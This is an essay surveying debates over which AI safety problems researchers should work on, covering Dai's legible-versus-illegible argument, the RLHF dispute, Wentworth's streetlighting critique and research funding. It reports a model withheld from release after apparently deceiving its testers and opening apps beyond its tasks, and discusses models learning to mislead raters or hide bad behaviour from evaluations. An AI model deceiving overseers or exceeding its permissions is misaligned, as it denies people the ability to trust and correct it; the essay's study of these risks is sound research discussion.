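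Work that saves a year on the illegible problems is worth H whether deployment waits or competition fixes its date, but the value of making those problems legible depends on which is true. If deployment waits, leaders will hold off until year 8 and the two-year gap disappears, which is as good as solving the problems early. If competition fixes the date, leaders understand the problems but deploy anyway, so the only gain comes from any new researchers the problems attract. The value of Dai's favourite work, making problems legible, therefore depends on the halt assumption as much as the warning against legible work does, and anyone who doubts the assumption has to discount both.

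Companies may also let deployment depend only partly on solving legible problems. Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models from human ratings, raised this possibility in reply to Critch. If a company releases a product as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level, research on reliability brings the release forward but leaves the product no safer. If the company weighs reliability against other qualities such as speed, the research also makes the product somewhat safer. Critch answered that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. The formula also covers partial dependence, so if a year of progress on legible problems brings deployment forward by three months, p is 25%.

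The estimate of 8 years may be far too low. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks it likely that one or more of the risks other than AI takeover will need a very long pause, perhaps of several decades. Defending people against AI manipulation, for example, may first require solving metaphilosophy. If the illegible problems need 30 years, legible work widens the gap from 24 years to 25. Dai also lists the possibility that short pauses are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. If so, the case for a long pause is stronger, but the case for avoiding legible work is weaker, because the year lost to legible work is worth little too.

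### Have companies waited?

The clearest example of waiting came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. By not releasing it, OpenAI gave up a model that it had expected to be a major improvement on the previous one, especially at working without human help.

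This case also supports Dai's advice about making problems legible, because deception of overseers, once a mostly hypothetical worry, has now stopped a release. But a model that lies and opens apps without permission is also a poor product, and a company might hold it back for commercial reasons alone.

The hold was also short. Gangwar describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra out earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, a week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the shelved model in October, so the public waited at most about two months for a successor.

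Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence for the second premise. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, as Epoch AI (June 2026) recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. If those safeguards made the launch possible, research on resisting misuse brought deployment forward, which fits Dai's argument. The earlier restriction may also have helped, because it gave the selected organisations time to secure their software.

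Companies may start waiting longer before they release models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It now asks for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and for a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The earlier review matters because, as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training. A company that delays only the public release could miss it.

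But plenty of evidence suggests that companies deploy AI systems even when visible problems remain unsolved. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Developers also keep releasing powerful models despite the weak safeguards that Casper and Mindermann describe. One commenter compared AI assistants to web software, which companies release early because users find the bugs and an update can fix them.

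Some developers regard early release as a safety measure. In an April 2023 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued that "early and frequent contact with reality" helps developers notice where their predictions went wrong. He also suggested releasing a series of slightly better AIs instead of making occasional large jumps. If he is right, waiting a year also delays the discovery of hidden problems that deployment would help reveal, which the model above leaves out. But early release is only safe while people can still repair the damage from a mistake.

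Past releases may be weak evidence of how leaders would treat a truly dangerous system. One of Dai's commenters saw many bad signs but thought existing models were not that dangerous. Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Companies also differ in what they treat as a reason to wait. Dai guesses that the most legible problem for xAI, in the sense of holding up deployment, is "wokeness".

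A careful company can't decide alone when AI is deployed. Suppose three companies lead the field and each has a 60% chance of waiting. If they decide independently, the chance that all three wait is 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Companies watch each other, so the figure could be higher or lower, but the chance that the whole industry waits is probably well below the chance that its most cautious company does.

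Solving a problem also can't bring deployment forward by more than the problem was delaying it, unless the solution also makes the product more useful. The two holds in 2026 each lasted about two months or less. Judging by those holds, the harm Dai describes is real but small, and it will grow if companies start holding dangerous models back for years.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

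The argument goes back to a long dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. RLHF helped turn models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions. It addressed a legible problem, since anyone could see that the older models often failed to do what users wanted.

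Christiano defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), mainly by arguing that harder work depended on it. He wanted to develop methods in which AI helps people judge tasks too difficult for them to judge alone, and these methods, like RLHF, train a model on costly human judgements. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought such training was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper flaws. It is hard to persuade anyone that RLHF will fail in some future situation when nobody has built it or seen it fail. In Dai's terms, solving a legible problem was a way to make a less legible one visible.

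*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* replies to this in a footnote. Dai doubts that the existing approaches to the harder problem are promising, and would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Christiano does not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment and asks researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure. He also concedes, in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that the best argument against the work's impact is that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. RLHF work is less valuable as a prerequisite for those methods if researchers can't yet use them.

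Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF sped up AI because it was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka estimated that its effect on AI capabilities was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought that RLHF had improved the underlying model only modestly. He gave more credit to the chat format, easy public access and the gap between how good the models already were and how good people thought they were. He argued that somebody would soon have closed that gap, and that crediting every comparable event on Habryka's scale would account for far more investment than had actually occurred. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

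Neither estimate relies on the halt assumption. RLHF made models more useful, and a more useful product attracts money even if no one waits for safety problems to be solved. So someone who rejects Dai's first premise still has to ask whether a piece of safety work also improves the product. Refusal training mostly does not, at least for users who want the refused answer, though it may reassure business customers.

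Christiano also thinks that speeding up AI by a few days did little harm, because few people were doing anything in 2018 to reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, losing a week would do more harm now, because the field is much larger and everyone in it would lose that week. But he expects delays to make later progress more abrupt, as people discover that they have underestimated AI, and thinks this cancels most of the benefit of going slowly.

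John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a different objection to RLHF. In the comments on Dai's post, he worries that the usual ways of making progress on legible problems often make the illegible problems "actively worse", and he gives RLHF as his main example. He is not very concerned about such progress giving people false confidence. RLHF probably makes illegible problems worse because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters, so bad behaviour that they can see becomes rarer, while a model that misleads them still scores well.

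This variant applies even if nobody delays deployment. Suppose the extra work on legible problems in the model increases the time needed to solve the illegible ones from 8 years to 9. With deployment fixed at year 5, exposure to legible problems falls by a year and exposure to illegible ones rises by a year, so the work has no net benefit if both kinds do equal harm per year. If deployment instead waits until the legible problems are solved, the time between deployment and solving the illegible problems grows from two years to four.

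Christiano answers the charge that RLHF covers up problems by noting that researchers can still train models without it. They can also have weak raters train a model and stronger raters check the results, which produces realistic cases of a model fooling its overseers. This is a good answer for researchers who want to study the problem, but it helps less with the product, because the public receives the model that learned to please its raters.

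Wentworth distrusts the form of Dai's version, in which nobody should make a straightforward improvement because other people will respond badly to it. His stock reply to such arguments is "good things are good", though he does not fully endorse it. Dai answered that capabilities researchers could defend their work in the same way, since it too does harm only if others deploy it too soon or fail to secure it. Wentworth sees a difference, because capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly. If he is right, someone who avoids capabilities work need not also avoid legible safety work.

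### Legible work that delays nothing

Some legible work has no effect on when AI is deployed. A comment on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* says that much of the safety effort on systems such as ChatGPT goes into writing a huge specification of how the model should behave, for example when someone asks it for medical advice or whether it is conscious. One of Dai's critics expected Carlsmith to work on Anthropic's specification, and argued that a mediocre specification would be very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. Without Carlsmith, the critic argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as fast, but with a worse specification, a higher risk of takeover and a worse future even if no takeover happened.

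Dai responded to a similar objection by narrowing the claim to safety problems that "are actually likely to gate deployment". This version is much easier to defend, but it is no longer an argument against legible work in general. To apply it, a researcher has to know which problems hold up releases, and people outside a company can rarely tell.

The need to make models resistant to misuse probably delays some releases, as the Mythos case suggests. One of Dai's commenters, who had spent time on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, decided after reading the post to care slightly less about protecting against them. But work on misuse can also delay release, because finding new jailbreaks gives leaders a reason to wait, while fixing them removes that reason. Another commenter mentioned papers in which attacks on safeguards do consistently well and defences do badly, and argued that such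 results support more cautious policy.

Carlsmith's defender also objected that legible problems tend to be more tractable. Researchers make the fastest progress when they can test a danger in practice, for example on "model organisms", models they deliberately train to misbehave. The danger is legible by then, so a researcher who follows Dai's advice may leave a problem just as it becomes easier to solve. The defender admitted that more people will be working on it at that stage.

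Dai's comparison explicitly assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable. In the model, if p is 20% and the two kinds of problem are equally harmful, saving a year on legible problems is worth 0.6 times as much as saving a year on illegible ones. Legible work is therefore the better choice if the same effort would save less than about seven months on illegible problems. Saving seven months seems optimistic for foundational questions in ethics, which philosophers have argued over for centuries.

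Others thought the argument was correct but familiar. They saw it as an application of replaceability, the principle that a person's impact is the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them. One commenter traced the argument to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. On the commenter's reading, which they admit involves a lot of interpretation, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are neglecting now but will take seriously by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI, so that a solution is ready when the companies want it. Dai would choose problems that the companies may never take seriously. The dispute is therefore mainly about which problems leaders will notice without help. Dai is pessimistic about philosophical problems, while many researchers who work on current techniques think that the faults of more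 capable AI will be obvious, just as reports of delusions among chatbot users have already made some faults obvious.

Replaceability and Dai's argument are also in tension. If a company would have done the same work in the same month anyway, an extra researcher does no good but does not bring deployment forward either. Legible work can do serious harm only where it makes a real difference, which is also where it does the most direct good. For most people who join a large, well-funded effort, the expected value of their work is better described as low than as negative.

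### Making a problem legible

People who accept the argument still need to know how to make a problem legible. One commenter proposed working out how companies are most likely to attempt alignment and how that attempt is most likely to go wrong, then explaining this clearly enough that the companies avoid the mistake. Another compared this to research on ageing, where they would look for the cheapest experiment that convinces other biologists which root cause is the right one, rather than try to invent a drug. A third stressed the audience's incentives, which a researcher learns about by talking to decision-makers.

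The work can also be part of a job at an AI company. When a commenter suggested that Carlsmith could make illegible problems clear to colleagues at Anthropic, Dai agreed and hoped this would happen. In a comment on another forum's copy of the post, Dai asked philosophers to make the problems clear to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, arguing that attacking the problems directly is very hard and probably not the best use of philosophers' time.

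Making a problem legible can change the value of further work on it. Suppose the legible problems take 6 years to solve, as before, and two illegible ones, A and B, take 8 and 10. If deployment waits only for the legible problems, it happens at year 6, four years before B is solved. Making A legible delays deployment to year 8 and cuts that gap to two years. But solving A a year faster then brings deployment forward to year 7 and widens the gap to three. Dai therefore advises researchers to move on once others understand their problem, even though careers and institutions tend to keep them working on it. A commenter objected that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to make people understand the rest of it.

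Dai similarly criticizes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, for concentrating on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. Dai argues that if somebody found a convincing solution to alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold back, even though other problems remained.

Gradual disempowerment is one of those other problems. A commenter who considers it illegible suggested that any success in alignment, on legible or illegible problems, could lead sooner to a world in which most people lose power. Someone with that view would apply Dai's warning to nearly the whole field. Measurable signs of lost influence would make the problem more legible, but leaders might still not delay deployment. If a model lies to its testers, they can hold it back until a better one passes. No single release causes gradual disempowerment,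 so there is no obvious point to stop, and the company that stops first loses business to the others. Governments would have a stronger reason than companies to act on such measurements.

Making even one obscure problem widely understood is slow. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* asked whether anyone outside MIRI's circle had made progress on the listed problems, and Dai could think of few examples. Dai preferred to measure success by how many leaders, officials and voters understand the problems, but admitted having little reach beyond LessWrong. Dai ends the post with some hopelessness about ever making all the problems clear to the people who matter.

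It therefore suggests a shortcut: convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see. They would then know that deploying an AI just because every visible problem looks solved is risky. The sceptic who had asked for a clear story of catastrophe thought the best way to convince them was to point to an esoteric problem that had become compelling. Deception by AI models has since become an example.

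However, there could always be one more unseen problem, so a leader who accepts this general warning needs some way to decide when to go ahead. In a comment on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai proposes stopping AI development now, searching patiently for the considerations that everyone has missed, and resuming only when people seem to have found all the most important ones.

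## Why researchers gather on tractable problems, and whether that is a mistake

While Dai considers what companies do once researchers have solved a well-known problem, Wentworth asks how problems become popular with researchers. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opens with a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. The man then admits that he lost them in the park, but says "this is where the light is". Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers do the same, which he calls streetlighting. They choose problems that are easy to make progress on, when they should choose bottleneck problems, which people must solve to survive advanced AI whatever else they solve.

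The post concentrates on how most of the field could have ended up streetlighting and what to do about it. It doesn't try to prove that this has happened, and refers doubters to earlier essays. Wentworth admits that his main explanation leaves open whether the easy problems are also the right ones.

### How hard problems lose their researchers

That explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers who have computer science degrees from a middling university. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check. In the usual example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know about the swap, but the people watching the video don't, so they cannot train it to tell them. Bob spends the same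 months on debate, where two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

Alice learns why ELK is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying. Wentworth believes Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. But it is easy to see that Bob has produced something, and very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on whatever is easy.

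A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, those on hard problems have a 20% chance of producing something visible, those on easy problems have an 80% chance, and anyone who produces nothing visible leaves. After one year, 10 remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After two years, 2 and 32 remain, so 94% of those left work on easy problems, regardless of which problems are more valuable.

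This assumes that results on hard problems are a matter of luck. If instead one newcomer in five has the right background for a hard problem and produces results every year, then all 10 who survive the first year also survive the second, and the other 40 have moved to work that suits them better. Alice's story fits this version, since Wentworth agrees that she was right to stop. But if hard problems take three years to yield anything, a yearly review removes all 50 people, including the 10 who would have succeeded. The harm done by selection therefore depends heavily on how long funders are willing to wait.

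Some readers thought the example assumed too much. One called Wentworth's verdict on ELK and debate "massively overconfident", because no proof rules out a messy combination of methods that works well enough. If that reader is right, Alice may have given up at the first obstacle. Another reader pointed out that few people publish failures. If Alice writes nothing about her months on ELK, the next newcomer may repeat them, while Bob's results attract more people to debate. A third recalled that cognitive neuroscience wasted a lot of effort on studies that others had already tried without success.

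Wentworth describes a similar kind of selection inside AI companies. A hypothetical chief executive, Sam, wants to win the race to build powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two prominent AI safety researchers, Eliezer and Paul. The three are named after OpenAI's chief executive, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Someone determined to race could just about read Paul's view as permission. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes.

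This part of the account has wide support. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who disliked most of the post, accepts that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. A critic of the companies estimates that they employ more than half of the field's talent. If that is roughly right, the companies' incentives affect which problems much of the field considers sensible.

### Turning away from the hard part

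Wentworth's second mechanism, "flinching away", explains why newcomers drift towards easy problems even before anyone has judged their results, which selection cannot explain. His third character, Carol, is also working on ELK when she notices how serious sensor tampering could be. In extreme cases it would make failures undetectable, so researchers could not learn from them by trial and error or use them to train the AI. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within seconds she realises that she can't see how to begin, and she goes back to something easier.

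Carol justifies her choice of problem after she has made it. She may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it. She may say that an easier version will still be useful, or that her work is meant for near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as worthwhile. Wentworth thinks arguing with any of these justifications is pointless, since Carol will soon find another.

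The evidence for the flinch is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt, and apparently kept inventing assumptions that made the level simpler. One reader asked whether researchers really behave like Carol, given that the field rewards people for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier researchers had openly said that they found the real problems too hard and had to "eat and have friends". Someone who had met between 100 and 200 AI safety people in two years reported that the vast majority were doing comfortable work. These accounts suggest that people often choose easier problems, but people might also choose them after weighing the options carefully.

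Each of Carol's justifications could also be true. Mathematicians routinely solve a simplified problem first, and some work on near-term AI may well help with later systems. If any reason she gives counts as a symptom, she cannot show that she chose well.

When LessWrong's users reassessed the post in the site's 2024 Review, one described it as "armchair psychologizing" about the mental shortcomings of people who disagree with its author. A theory about why researchers choose a problem can't show that their work is useless. If debate turns out to make AI safer, it will do so whatever Bob's reasons were for working on it. Such theories are also easy to apply to the person proposing them. Kwa read most of the post as a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share its author's taste for physics-style approaches.

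### Whether partial progress will fit the final solution

Wentworth's stronger argument is about the work itself, and he made it in the discussion below the post, in reply to Leo Gao, a language model researcher. Gao had compared him to the linguists and computer vision researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns and so made no progress towards real understanding. Larger networks turned out to be a big step forward, even if something else is still missing, so progress on a hard problem need not come from working on it directly. Gao added that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway.

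Wentworth partly accepted this but proposed testing whether partial work would remain useful once someone had solved the rest of the problem. Solving the rest will change several things that nobody can yet predict, so anyone who works on something other than the bottleneck can't know what their work will have to fit. He thinks most work on present-day models fails this test.

Suppose people will survive advanced AI only if they solve an easy part of the problem, which has an 80% chance of being solved, and a hard part, which has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of solving both is 4%. Raising the hard part's chance by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the total, while the same gain on the easy part adds 0.05. Easy work is therefore the better choice only if a researcher can raise the easy part's chance by more than 16 times as many points as they could raise the hard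 part's. If today's easy work has only a one in four chance of fitting the eventual solution to the hard part, that threshold rises to 64 times.

These figures assume that researchers know which part is the bottleneck, and Kwa's main reply to Wentworth is that they don't. The lists of core problems that the post relies on differ, and Christiano once published 27 points on which he disagreed with one of Yudkowsky's lists. If there are five equally plausible bottlenecks and only one is real, the multiple of 16 falls to about 3, and many researchers could do better than that by choosing something they are good at. Kwa therefore regards much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting as correct prioritisation by tractability. Kwa also guesses that staying too long with a doomed approach has done about as much damage as streetlighting, and points to the leading agendas of 2018 that have made little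 progress since.

The calculation also assumes that easy work is worthless unless somebody solves the hard part. But making chatbots resist jailbreaks can prevent an attack this year even if nobody ever learns to align a superintelligent system. Someone who values that benefit should count it in favor of the easy work. Wentworth's argument applies much better to research whose only purpose is to contribute to a later, complete solution.

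He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thinks most of that work is poor too, but that interpretability doesn't reward the wrong work too heavily and might be on course to handle the core problems if people had ten times as long as he expects. In the rest of AI safety, he worries more that the most popular work is poor than that the average work is. Gao answered that the most popular work in AI itself had also been poor. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the 2020 paper that showed how predictably models improve with size. If Gao is right, a field can be close to success while its most popular work is unimportant. That is reassuring about AI safety as a whole, but it also gives individual researchers a reason to look beyond what is popular.

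Another reviewer, who found the post insightful, questioned whether researchers should aim at a central problem at all, arguing that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do excellent alignment research by trying to understand AI deeply. Someone replying to Wentworth cited Darwin and Einstein, who spent years on their main questions without publishable results. Einstein took about ten years to get from the first inkling to the result. But both knew a great deal about their subjects, and we have forgotten most people who spent a decade on a question and found nothing.

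### Recruiting people who can find a way in

Someone who can already see how to start on a hard problem has less reason to avoid it and a better chance of getting results that keep them funded. Wentworth therefore proposes recruiting such people. He thinks they need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and he has found that physicists often see how to start as soon as they understand the problem. He later explained that he values their extensive knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. They notice that a problem resembles something they know and borrow the tools that worked there.

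Wentworth blames the present situation on student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He argues that these clubs recruit ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lack the technical background. He has tried training people and thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wants the newcomers to form a largely separate community, so that the existing field does not draw them towards easier work. His model for this is ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment.

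The description of the clubs looks wrong for at least one important route into the field. A commenter from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, reported that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Most applicants came through personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses or websites, and student groups ranked last among the main sources. One of ILIAD's organisers also rejected the sweeping dismissal of other work. The organiser defended debate and even frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, which may influence policy more than deep science does.

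Research on scientists who change subject gives another reason for caution. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far scientists and inventors had moved from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact their new work had, and this penalty has grown over five decades. A physicist who takes up AI safety moves a long way. But the study measures average impact, and Wentworth's plan could succeed even if most of the physicists achieved little, as long as a few solved something important.

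### What obvious work offers

A researcher working on an obvious problem finds out quickly whether an idea is any good. Suppose 20% of a set of jailbreaks work against a chatbot and a new filter cuts this to 10%. If the researcher tests 200 prompts without the filter and another 200 with it, the difference is nearly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The experiment may take an afternoon. Someone with a theory of gradual disempowerment has only one world economy to observe, has to wait years for it to change, and cannot rerun it without AI.

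Quick feedback matters because people are bad at long chains of reasoning that they cannot check. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, made this point in response to Dai's worries about philosophy, adding that good philosophy also needs regular contact with reality. One critic of Wentworth applies the point to the whole history of alignment. Early theorists reasoned from analogies with evolution and sometimes imagined an AI with unlimited computing power, and the critic thinks the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment with real models. Defenders of the theorists reply that all of computer science uses such idealisations, and that anyone predicting what a superintelligent system would do soon falls back on the same analogies.

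The history of technology gives experimenters some support. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2017 that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they understood optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. This order was tolerable for most inventions because a failed prototype harmed few people. It would be much worse for an AI that nobody could switch off, which is the case Wentworth has in mind.

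Measurement can also mislead, and *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why a good result may not mean that a system is safe. An AI may have learned to hide bad behaviour, or it may behave well only while people are in control. Today's systems may be too simple to show the dangers of later ones, and later systems may be so far beyond human experience that nobody knows what to test. Tests for deception face all four problems, while jailbreak research avoids most of them as long as the attacker is human and the harmful answer is easy to recognise.

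Obvious work also has users waiting for it. A company that wants to release a chatbot can add a better filter within weeks, and the filter will then protect people and face attacks the researcher didn't anticipate. A formal theory of how civilisations shape their members' goals has no such users waiting, so even a correct one may go unused.

Newcomers probably benefit most from narrow problems, which let them practise running experiments, noticing mistakes and writing up results many times. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth asking, is much harder to teach. MATS put a lot of effort into teaching it, at least until 2024, and people who know the programme describe the results as mixed at best. They blame the lack of feedback, since nobody could tell whether a participant's taste had improved.

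One researcher became much happier after no longer trying to produce paper after paper. The researcher thought that a single good paper is valuable because it shows that a newcomer can do the work, but that almost all junior researchers have incentives to keep chasing papers for too long. The researcher would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Neglected topics also have small, bounded projects, as the list by Kulveit's co-author shows, so a newcomer can get some of the benefits of quick feedback without joining a crowded field.

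### The dispute over jobs and funding

In 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote that the median AI safety researcher should be much more ambitious and that job and funding incentives discourage this. He wrote the post mainly to thank people who had taken risks on ambitious research that had not worked out, or had not yet, but people replying to it argued about whether the incentives were real.

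The first critic agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards whatever matters to the company now, but disagreed about funding. The critic thought LessWrong's readers were already too enthusiastic about new and ambitious ideas. In the critic's view, interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because it took up so many people who could have done other work, and the ambitious mood around it had made the research worse. But the critic was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that set out the ELK problem, had attempted its ambitious work.

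Braun answered by distinguishing two groups that the post had treated as one. Some people give up money and recognition for research they think is valuable, ambitious or not. Others try to solve fundamental problems whose solutions would greatly improve people's ability to control AI. Braun's examples of ambitious work with high expected value included agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that resembles the brain. When the critic pointed out that Byrnes already had funding, Braun replied that Byrnes could probably earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

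A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said that over the previous year the funder had made about $40 million in grants for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The recipients all wanted to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew LessWrong's literature very well. Much of the money had been granted in the last few months, and the grantmaker had probably overlooked other such grants. The total was more than Coefficient Giving had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. The grantmaker thought this limited how strong the bias against ambition could be, but did not think it settled the question.

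If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $40 million would pay for 160 of them for a year, which is a lot in a field with about 600 technical researchers. The $40 million cannot include all of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Timaeus and Resolution, so Coefficient Giving's total for work that some would call ambitious may be much higher. Braun's claim about funding therefore looks weak for mathematical research, but it is stronger for other kinds of nonobvious work. Hardly any research on gradual disempowerment would meet the three conditions, since much of it is economics, political science or history. Another commenter, writing elsewhere, argued that funders have heavily favoured technical work because its success is easier to judge.

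Other funders also support hard mathematical problems. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a British government programme, is funding 15 small projects of up to £500,000 each, including one on ELK. The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up in 2025, has £27 million for alignment research and has chosen its first 60 grants. A newcomer like Alice would have more places to apply for funding today than Wentworth's story suggests.

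She would still have to persuade someone that her proposal was good. One participant in the exchange guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and that many of them have strong opinions and their own research to do. The participant was 80% confident but had never been present for such a decision. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* similarly reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* adds that a single grantmaker who cares about an area can probably make a lot of work happen there. Both pieces were written to recruit grantmakers, so they may overstate how much one person can do.

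It is easier to apply for funding in obvious areas. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed research areas that the funder had chosen with technical advisers, and invited even people who had "barely thought about them" to apply. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months. This was separate from the $40 million in the Braun exchange, and would be spent more than twice as fast, at $8 million a month. A newcomer without a strong record has a much better chance with a list like this than with a proposal that only a few dozen people can judge.

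*Returning to ARC*, by a researcher who is going back to work there, is closer to Braun's view. ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, then use them to detect misalignment. The author calls this "an ambitious bet that attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on" and feels that the safety community undervalues such work. But even Braun's first critic made an exception for ARC, so the problem may be more that few people join this kind of research than that they think little of it.

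Jobs and the feeling that time is short discourage ambition more clearly than grants do. Jacob Hilton of ARC told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may think, "We can't be standing around writing." Transformer says the field has built its own system for training, funding and publishing, which lets young researchers keep pace with each new model. That system also makes it hard to spend three years on a question without producing results.

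Two replies to Braun questioned whether researchers should be more ambitious. One warned that ambitious researchers often ignore interesting questions because they can't yet see how to scale them up, and recommended creative and beautiful research instead. The other argued that the median researcher is probably new and should not aim much higher yet. Braun largely agreed, and encouraged new researchers to do narrow work as long as they know they are doing it and why.

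### Evidence from other sciences

AI safety is too young a field for anyone to know whether it neglects risky work to its detriment. Studies of older sciences help, though several of these studies rely mainly on publication and citation counts to assess research.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed more than 6.4 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry from 1934 to 2008. They linked two chemicals whenever an abstract mentioned both, then checked whether each paper repeated a known link or made a new one. More than 60% of papers made no new link, and the mix of strategies stayed stable over the period. Foster et al. found that innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but concluded that the extra reward did not make up for the risk of having nothing to publish.

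Suppose a risky project would earn 50% more citations than a safe one if published. A scientist who cared only about citations would attempt it only if its chance of publication were at least two-thirds that of the safe project. Foster and his colleagues could not count failed projects because their database contained only published work. They inferred from the careers of prizewinners that scientists occasionally take on risky projects in the hope of extraordinary recognition.

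The result supports Wentworth's selection story by showing how sensible people can produce a cautious field without anyone flinching from hard problems. It applies only partly to AI safety. Researchers there can post a partial or failed result on a forum the same day, which makes failure less damaging than in chemistry. But a tenured chemist keeps a salary after a failed experiment, and someone on a six-month grant may not. Also, a new link between two chemicals indicates novelty but is weak evidence of importance.

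In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied how long novel work takes to win recognition, using research articles published in 2001 and indexed in the Web of Science, a database covering all disciplines. A paper counted as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if those journals were less related. About 11% of papers made any new pairing. The most novel ones were cited less in their first few years and appeared in less prestigious journals. After about 15 years, though, they were roughly 60% more likely than papers with no new pairing to be among the most cited 1%. A typical novel paper still had a less than 2% chance of reaching that group.

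Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) later compared the measure with labels that biomedical experts had given to papers, such as containing new findings or an interesting hypothesis. The measure mostly failed to match the labels, while an older one based on unusual combinations of references did better. The delay may therefore apply more to papers that combine distant fields than to novel papers in general.

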